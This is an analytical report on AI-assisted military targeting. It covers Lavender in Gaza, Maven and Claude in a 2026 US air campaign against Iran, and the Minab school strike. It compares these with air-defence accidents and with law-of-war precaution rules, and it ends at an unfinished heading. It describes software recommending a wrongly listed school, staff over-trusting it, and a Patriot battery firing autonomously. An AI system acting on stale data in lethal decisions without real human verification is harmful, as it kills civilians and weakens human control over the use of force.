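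The limit on how many bystanders a strike may kill can matter more than Lavender's accuracy. Suppose an air force bombs 1,000 homes, aims at the wrong man in 10 percent of them, and kills five bystanders in each strike. It kills 5,100 civilians, of whom 5,000 are bystanders and 100 are the men it misidentified. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 people, while killing one fewer bystander in every strike would save 1,000.

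Software estimated the number of bystanders too. One soldier told the Post how his unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that figure by the number of people who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

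In a district of 4,000 people, 1,000 connected phones would produce a green light. But if each phone's owner were with one child who had no phone, 2,000 people might be there, half the population. A district average also can't show whether a particular building is full, and power cuts make phone counts even less reliable. The soldier said the army might once have phoned residents to check whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a related tool that used phone locations to monitor whether people had obeyed the order to leave northern Gaza.

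The Palestinian health ministry reported about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks. According to UN figures in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the war had killed at least 64,656 Palestinians, including more than 18,000 children. The ministry's figures don't separate civilians from fighters, and nobody has published a count of deaths in strikes that began with a proposal from the Gospel or Lavender. The IDF says its tools have reduced harm to civilians. Even if they have, the looser rules on bystanders could easily have cancelled out the benefit.

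Supporters of the technology also argue that finding targets faster shortens a war. Blaise Misztal, of a US institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, told the Post that this would mean fewer casualties. The war in Gaza was then in its fourteenth month, so fast targeting at the start had not ended it quickly, though it might have lasted longer without the software.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

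The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Israel hit at least 750 more, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The US total was more than 3,000 after just under a week, according to the Breaking Defense article *3,000 strikes, 43 ships hit* (2026), and had reached 11,000 by about the end of March, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the US campaign, gave a total of more than 13,000 on 6 April in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

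| Day of the campaign | US targets so far | Average per day since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 330 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 330 |
| 32 | 11,000 | 320 |
| 38 | 13,000 | 330 |

The overall average is about 340 a day, but the first day's total was three times that of a typical later day. All the totals are rounded, and the daily numbers varied more than the averages show. CSIS found that the bombing intensified between days 7 and 10, then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

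These are counts of targets, not strikes. A single target might need several bombs, or a second attack a week later. Reports often confuse the two. Breaking Defense used "strikes" in its headline and "targets" in its text, and Kane and Chaudhry describe the 13,000 as strikes. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) mentions more than 800 strikes on the last night, well over twice the average daily number of targets.

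Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, described the opening of the Iran operations as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo more than doubled. By either account, the United States must have managed roughly 500 targets a day in 2003 without Maven.

That makes another widely quoted comparison look doubtful. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do* calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That would put the earlier limit at about 100 targets a day, a fifth of what the Iraq comparison implies. The tenfold figure probably describes how many targets a staff can process, not how many an air force can bomb. The same article quotes an unnamed official saying that language models made targeting another five times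 faster. Together the two gains would make targeting 50 times faster, but the opening attack was only about twice as large as the one in Iraq.

### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

Maven's users work from a live map that combines many sources of data. CENTCOM had 179 such sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone picture. A user can select the target and compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order an attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this and moved the information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

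The version of Maven used in the Iran campaign also contained Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Klare (2026) says in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after reading damage reports. People familiar with the operations told Manson that Claude had become central to those operations.

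Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role. It says Claude doesn't recommend targets directly but helps users work with Maven's other parts, many of which are older than any language model. The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. If an officer asks for all known missile batteries near a port and Claude assembles the list from existing databases, one person might say Claude generated the targets and another that it only fetched them. The order of the list would still influence which batteries the officer looked at first.

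Anthropic lost its place in the programme during the campaign. It had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave contractors six months to stop using its products.

Cooper told the media on 11 March that people always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, as reported in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. His spokesman told Manson that AI first screened incoming data, which left analysts more time for verification. Both statements fit the definition of a decision-support system. Neither specifies how long a person spent on each target or how often anyone rejected one.

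Officials want much higher rates than the campaign reached. The Army was already aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour in 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry report Project Maven's claim that it has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. That is five times the first day's total in Iran and matches the fivefold gain that the official attributed to language models.

A staff could get through all 13,000 targets in 13 hours at 1,000 decisions an hour, or in less than three days at 5,000 a day. Cooper said that processes that once took hours or days now took seconds. Vision of Humanity, a site run by a peace research institute, suggests that he seemed to confirm the hourly goal, but he was describing how long some tasks took, not how many decisions his staff made. Among the days of the US campaign with published totals, the busiest averaged about 42 targets an hour.

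### How much of the pace came from software

Planners had finished much of the work for the first day before the war began. CSIS says US forces started with CENTCOM's long-standing target list. Maven may have helped update the list or assign the aircraft, but planners could have spent months on both.

The number of aircraft and ships also limited the pace of strikes. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) lists stealth bombers and fighters among the first day's forces. CENTCOM's later fact sheet includes three types of heavy bomber, several types of fighter, aircraft carriers, submarines and rocket artillery. With the same software but half as many aircraft, more targets would have been left waiting to be struck.

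The pace then fell by two-thirds. This drop would be surprising if slow target selection had been the main obstacle and Maven had removed it. According to CSIS, planners were probably saving expensive long-range missiles, aircraft needed maintenance, and crews needed rest. It adds that the original target list was probably running out, and that staff still needed time to identify and validate new targets and plan the attacks. Maven may have shortened that work greatly, but it evidently didn't produce thousands of new targets a day that the force was ready to strike.

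Software probably helped most with dynamic targets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets appeared after aircraft were already in the air. That is 31 percent, or more than 100 a day. Staff can't prepare for these months ahead, and a tool that finds a launcher and the nearest armed aircraft on one screen would save minutes. The Pentagon has not published how long staff spent on such targets with and without Maven. According to Al-Monitor (2026), both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed.

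Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran*, repeats a claim by a research centre linked to the United Arab Emirates that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from finding the target to completing the attack. The figure deserves suspicion because it is unclear how an outside organisation could time a secret operation to the second. Even if it is right, it excludes the time spent learning where Khamenei would be.

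### Fewer missiles, but a closed strait

The US government said it wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to ensure that Iran never had nuclear weapons. The day after Iran accepted a ceasefire on 7 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military had achieved every objective. Caine reported that US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defences, sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet and attacked about 90 percent of its weapons factories, together with Israel. These are the attackers' own estimates, and hitting a factory doesn't always stop production.

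The best evidence that a fast start helped is the fall in Iranian missile fire. By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. Heinrichs calculates in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* that the launch rate fell by about 90 percent within 100 hours. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* attributes the limit on Iran's fire to a shortage of launchers, because Iran had lost about 75 percent of them. Each time Iran fired from a remaining launcher, it gave US and Israeli forces another chance to find that launcher.

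Speed should matter most against targets like mobile launchers, so this result fits the theory well. But other causes may have contributed. CSIS suggests that strikes on Iran's leaders had disrupted its chain of command, especially at first, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining weapons.

Iran could still do damage after its launches fell by 90 percent. According to a commentary published by RUSI, it launched an average of 33 missiles and 94 drones a day from the fifth day on. Some Gulf states reported shooting down 80 to 90 percent of the missiles and drones fired at them. If that rate applied everywhere, 13 to 25 a day would still have got through. Iran retaliated against a dozen countries, and nearly 70 percent of the missiles and drones that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were headed for its oil-rich east or for particular oil facilities.

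Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. It could do this without matching US firepower because a few attacks can persuade shipowners to stay away. Just Security notes that as the war continued with the strait closed, US targets increasingly included sites with both military and civilian uses. As in Gaza, the attacker kept bombing beyond its early target list and widened its range of targets, though there is no evidence that software led to that decision in Iran.

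The April ceasefire did not settle the war. In June, President Trump signed a deal at Versailles that set a 60-day deadline for ending the war and reaching a nuclear agreement, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). The truce lasted little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). In August, Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear programme was still unresolved.

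By late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and attacked ships in it. On 24 November Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reported that Iran was tightening the closure. On 4 December Trump warned that US strikes could resume without a lasting agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*.

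The strikes badly damaged Iran's forces and may well have brought about the first ceasefire, but they didn't secure the open strait or the nuclear agreement that the ceasefire was meant to lead to. Defense One quotes Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. A slower campaign might have ended no better, and would have given Iran's launchers more time to fire. But the most difficult choices were what to demand and what to do if Iran closed the strait, and faster target selection couldn't make them easier.

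### What the missile stocks allowed

*Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), counts 5,197 munitions in the first four days, or about 1,300 a day. RUSI's total for 16 days was about 11,000, so the rate fell to about 480 a day over the next 12 days. FPRI argues that a country in such a war has to fight with nearly the same arsenal it started with, because factories can't replace the weapons in time.

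The United States sustained its bombing partly by switching to cheaper weapons. Once it had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences, its aircraft could fly over the country and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, instead of firing long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. Hitting 13,000 targets with one missile each would cost $45.5 billion, compared with less than $1.3 billion with one bomb each. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* shows the effect of such savings on the whole campaign, whose cost fell from about $1.9 billion a day in the first six days to less than $0.9 billion a day in the next six.

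The cheaper bombs did not replace the interceptors that defended bases and cities, and RUSI warned that some interceptors and long-range missiles were close to running out. A later CSIS study, described in The Times of India's *How long can US stay at war with Iran*, found that the United States had enough weapons to keep fighting Iran, but would need years to rebuild some stocks and would find it much harder to fight China at the same time. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the US Navy has since asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk missile production. It finds no evidence that targeting software caused the request, but predicts that such software will make forces use up weapons faster.

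### Civilian deaths in Iran

The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that monitors Iran, has recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, about 15 percent of them children, according to Vision of Humanity. Roughly a tenth of the civilians died when one US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab on the first day.

Most of the other deaths are difficult to attribute to one country because US and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran at the same time. Together they had hit more than 15,000 targets by day 14, and CSIS estimates that Israel accounted for more than half. A rate of 13 deaths per 100 targets, calculated by dividing 1,700 deaths by the 13,000 US targets, would wrongly attribute everyone Israel killed to the United States. Splitting the deaths in proportion to each country's number of targets would also be unreliable, because a strike on a commander's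 home in Tehran is likely to endanger more people than a strike on a ship.

To learn whether software had proposed a target, investigators would need the Pentagon's records of where each target came from, who checked it and what they saw. Knowing which air force dropped the bomb would not be enough.

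## Accident investigations: what went wrong when time was short

Officials have told reporters a good deal about how the primary school in Minab, Iran, which US missiles hit on the first day of the war, got onto the US target list and who checked the target. Older accidents with air defences and warning systems have fuller public records. In those cases the people on duty had only minutes or seconds to decide, but haste did not always cause the mistake.

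### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force separate from the regular army. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the new separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

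In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the US military uses to develop targets, so commanders never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

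In the last days of February 2026, US forces received the order for an opening attack, and staff had to finalise more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. The school's coordinates were based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a preliminary finding reported in March by KPAX, a Montana television station.

The attack came on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation, describes the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and left two young relatives waiting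 for their own father. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

Iran has not published a full list of the dead, and the counts differ.

| Who counted | Deaths | Of whom children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | Most |
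| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |

The last two rows seem to come from the same number. AP gives 168 as the total, while CNN gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) includes the prosecutor's figure. Airwars' lower figure is the best documented, because its researchers identified each of the 157 people by name.

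### The checks that could have caught the mistake

The software that staff used to develop targets displayed warnings about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, senior officials ignored repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", and their decision contributed directly to the strike. Analysts could not update everything before the attack began.

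People would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who noticed something odd commonly asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether a reviewer requested this for Minab. But a reviewer who saw only an old picture of a naval base would have had no reason to request the comparison that would have revealed the school. Software could have compared images for all 1,000 targets, whether or not a reviewer noticed anything odd.

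Two further checks depended on staff and commanders. One was the optional vetting by intelligence agencies, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The other was review by civilian-harm specialists, who did not look at the site. Bloomberg reported that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. In a month of 20 eight-hour days, ten people could spend about an hour and a half on each of 1,000 targets, but one person could spend less than ten minutes.

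The cuts also stopped a Pentagon office from updating the no-strike lists, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there. He told AP that the lists were out of date before the cuts and that people in the Pentagon knew it.

Maven's role is the most disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. According to Erfan, some staff expected Maven to detect the outdated intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying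 data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which the software did warn its users. They could both be right if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven. Or the warnings may have given only the age of a file, while staff relied on Maven to flag newer evidence that contradicted it. The difference matters for blame, because an official who dismissed a warning took a known risk, while one who saw no warning was relying on the software for a job that its maker says it was never meant to do. All these sources also have a stake in who is blamed, since intelligence staff look better if commanders were in a hurry, and commanders look better if the data or the software was at fault.

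### Whether haste caused the Minab strike

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the 2021 Kabul strike and a 2015 US attack that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. The 2015 attack happened before Project Maven existed, which shows that US forces can hit a protected building without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also blames people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

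A RUSI commentary puts more weight on tempo. It argues that people should make their judgements before the fast phase of an operation, when they have full information and no deadline. Its model is Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, whose violent phase lasted less than an hour with no recorded failures of control.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Midnight Hammer hit only three sites. If one target in 500 were wrong in every campaign, however carefully staff worked, a campaign against three targets would have a 0.6 percent chance of including a mistake, and a campaign against 1,000 would have an 86 percent chance of including at least one. A clean record over three sites is therefore little evidence about the method. The advice still suits Minab well, because the school had been in the same place for ten years and staff could have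 checked it in January.

The error had been in the database for years, and slow reviews had failed to remove it. Another week would not have helped if reviewers had spent it looking at the same outdated picture. But if CNN's sources are right, haste explains why the last check failed. Warnings had already flagged the files that needed a second look, so staff did not have to recheck all 1,000. If, hypothetically, 200 files carried a warning, spending half an hour on each would have taken 100 hours, or a day for 13 people. Commanders could also have left the flagged fixed sites for the second day.

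Commanders chose the date and the number of targets, and both choices reduced the time for checking. The deadline was therefore different from one that an incoming missile imposes.

### What the inquiries found and what changed

Within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment indicated to US officials that their own forces were probably responsible, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The third stage, in which DIA analysts normally study all the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said that a separate investigation had replaced it, but another source said the two could have run at the same time.

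The separate investigation reached Central Command in April. Admiral Brad Cooper said on 19 May that the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its work (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in July. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the November midterm elections.

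The delay may have harmed more than accountability. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have learned from them.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own report in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a hit next door. That conclusion does not establish that anyone knew children were inside. On intent, the mission found recklessness, and it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", as quoted by Anzalone (2026)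 in *UN Report*. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk, so the ignored warnings would be highly relevant. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it worked without the Pentagon's records. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding.

Central Command has meanwhile worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also uses more public information and has tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

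These changes use fast software for verification, where it could help a lot, but Maven still can't correct the main intelligence databases. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes it from that day's list, the school can reappear on the next list unless someone also corrects the database. The flags also won't help if officers ignore them, as CNN's sources say officers did in February.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

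On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the cruiser's crew, who thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter, fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data the ship's Aegis system recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One had also reported a military code. He had left his equipment set to the distance of the airfield at Bandar Abbas, so the code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground there.

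Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought some of the crew became convinced that they faced an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted later information to fit that belief. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". The displays made such distortion easier because they showed the aircraft's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether it was rising or falling.

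Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. The report treats this lack of time as a significant cause, and simple arithmetic supports it. The airliner had climbed to about 12,000 feet in seven minutes, or about 850 feet every half-minute, so two careful altitude readings half a minute apart would have shown that it was climbing. When Rogers fired, the airliner was about ten nautical miles away and flying at about 380 knots, about a minute and a half from the ship. He had time to wait the half-minute, though waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been an F-14 about to attack.

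Lack of time was only part of the problem. David Carlson, commander of the nearby frigate Sides, watched the same aircraft over the same minutes and judged it no threat. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle that its captain had helped bring about. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the incident, acknowledged in 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. As at Minab, an earlier command decision had left much less time for checking.

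### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Vincennes's crew misread a machine that was right. In 2003 two US Patriot air defence units acted on a machine that was wrong.

On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet on its way back to base. Because of how the jet was flying, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried the jet electronically and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the jet's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

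The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily consult anyone. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, which makes this the clearest case in which a little more time would probably have saved lives.

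On 2 April Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, in his F/A-18 over Iraq. The system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready when the false missile appeared on the screen. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. A person had approved the shot at the Tornado, but here Patriot was acting as an autonomous weapon. The crew seem not to have realised that readying the launchers would cause the system to fire.

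The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would be right about friendly aircraft 99.99 percent of the time. It would still produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust the system could easily miss how unreliable its alarms were because its overall record would be excellent.

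### Flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq and expected the United States to hit back. At 6:12 a.m. a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, took off from Tehran. Within three minutes a Revolutionary Guard air defence unit had fired the first of two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died.

In its final report of 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a chain of errors. The unit had moved during the night, and its crew had not realigned the radar properly. The radar's bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an aircraft that had just left the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator mistook it for a cruise missile. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required. The Guard's aerospace commander said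 the operator had ten seconds to decide. By the timings in the Iranian report, he had somewhat longer, but still less than a minute from detection to launch.

A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. It also found that Iran had not properly explained or documented its account. The details of the radar and the failed message come from Iran's government, whose forces shot down the plane.

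Another minute with that radar might not have helped the operator, because it would have kept giving him the wrong direction. He needed information from someone else. Iran's report says that military controllers had cleared the flight before it left, so others in the same air defence network knew it was an airliner. As with the analyst's note on Minab, that information didn't reach the person who needed it.

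Senior officials had far more time than he did. They had hours to close the airspace after launching their own missiles, but they let airliners keep taking off.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that used satellites to detect missile launches. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

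In interviews many years later, Petrov said he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and distrusted the satellite system because it was new. When he considered the number of missiles, he was in effect using a likelihood ratio, which the Kabul analysts got wrong. Suppose the alarm alone made a real attack and a fault seem equally likely. If one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and half of all faults would show five, the odds are 50 to 1 against an attack. Petrov used knowledge of how a nuclear war would start that wasn't built into the computer system.

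The missiles would have needed about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had several minutes to think and could then see whether the ground radars detected anything. He said he was far from certain, and that 23 minutes passed before he knew nothing was coming. An operator with ten seconds could not have waited for a second sensor.

The story depends heavily on Petrov's own memory, and some popular versions exaggerate his power. He could not launch anything himself, only advise people who could, and they might also have doubted the alarm.

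### What more time would have changed

| Case | Time available | What went wrong | Would more time have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minab, 2026 | Years to correct the database; days to finish the list | Old data, which staff did not recheck | Only if staff had used it to get recent information |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Crew misread largely correct data | Probably, though another captain judged correctly in the same time |
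| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Software misclassified the jet; crew trusted it | Yes, according to the British inquiry |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Very little | False missile track; system in automatic mode | Probably, if the crew had kept the system from firing by itself |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Under 1 minute | Misaligned radar; operator fired without permission | Only with a working link to someone better informed |
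| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Several minutes, with missiles half an hour away | Satellites raised a false alarm; the officer rejected it | He had enough |

Whether more time would have helped depends mostly on whether waiting would have produced new evidence. It would have in two cases, because the Tornado's path would have changed and the Iranian airliner would have kept climbing. At Minab, the old file would have stayed the same until somebody checked another source, and the same was largely true of the misaligned radar in Tehran.

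Only Minab involved the kind of software that has made targeting faster. The other accidents happened in air defence, where crews believed something was coming towards them. Those accidents are better evidence about autonomous weapons and automatic warnings than about Maven.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators usually open an inquiry after something terrible has happened, so their reports are a poor guide to how often haste leads to mistakes. In four of the six cases above, people had less than four minutes, but air defence crews who decide correctly are usually in a hurry as well. If two-thirds of all such decisions are hurried, then four out of six accidents would, on average, involve hurried decisions even if haste made no difference. In 2003, Patriot units under the same pressure as the two that killed friendly aircrew destroyed ballistic missiles aimed at coalition troops.

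Mistakes that somebody catches rarely become public. Petrov's decision is the exception, and it became widely known only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If an analyst removed a different school from the Iran list on 27 February, nobody outside the Pentagon has heard about it. The system of checks would look close to useless if it had caught one such mistake, and good but not good enough if it had caught fifty. Central Command could now count how many targets Maven's new checks flag, how many of those flags are right, and how long each takes to resolve.

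Waiting too long can also kill people. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked it but did not fire, and it hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy removed the captain from command, and the US then made it clearer in its rules for the Gulf that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. When Rogers had to decide about the aircraft from Bandar Abbas less than 14 months later, the Stark was his most recent example of what could happen if he waited.

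## What the rules ask of human reviewers, and whether speed leaves room for it

The law of war sets no minimum time for checking a target. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the treaty, but the US military's manual on the law of war also requires feasible precautions.

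### Whether faster software raises the standard

"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A ship's captain with an aircraft closing in can do less than a planner who has a month to prepare. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what the standard requires when software saves time.

Drew Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend 3 percent of their time on analysis, which is less than two minutes in an hour's work on a target. If software gathered all the information, an analyst could spend the whole hour thinking about one target, or could give more than 30 targets the same brief analysis as before. Both are practicable, but the checking improves only if the analyst uses the time saved to think longer about the same target.

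One argument is that a precaution becomes feasible once it takes little time and effort. Comparing old and new satellite images of 1,000 sites might once have taken a staff weeks. If software can do it in an afternoon, a commander who skips it needs a good reason. The opposing argument is that military considerations also count, so a commander may spend the saved time on other targets, especially if the enemy is firing missiles from those targets. Under a strict version of the first argument, an army with good software would also have to meet a higher standard than a poorer army attacking the same town.

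The first argument seems stronger for fixed targets, where a short delay usually matters little, and the second for mobile launchers. It is harder to say whether a deadline counts as one of the "circumstances" if the commander chose it, as happened before Minab. If self-imposed deadlines always excused weak checks, commanders could lower the legal standard by asking for more targets.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) accepts that faster analysis could help reduce civilian harm but warns that the faster pace can make it harder to comply with the law.

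### What Directive 3000.09 requires

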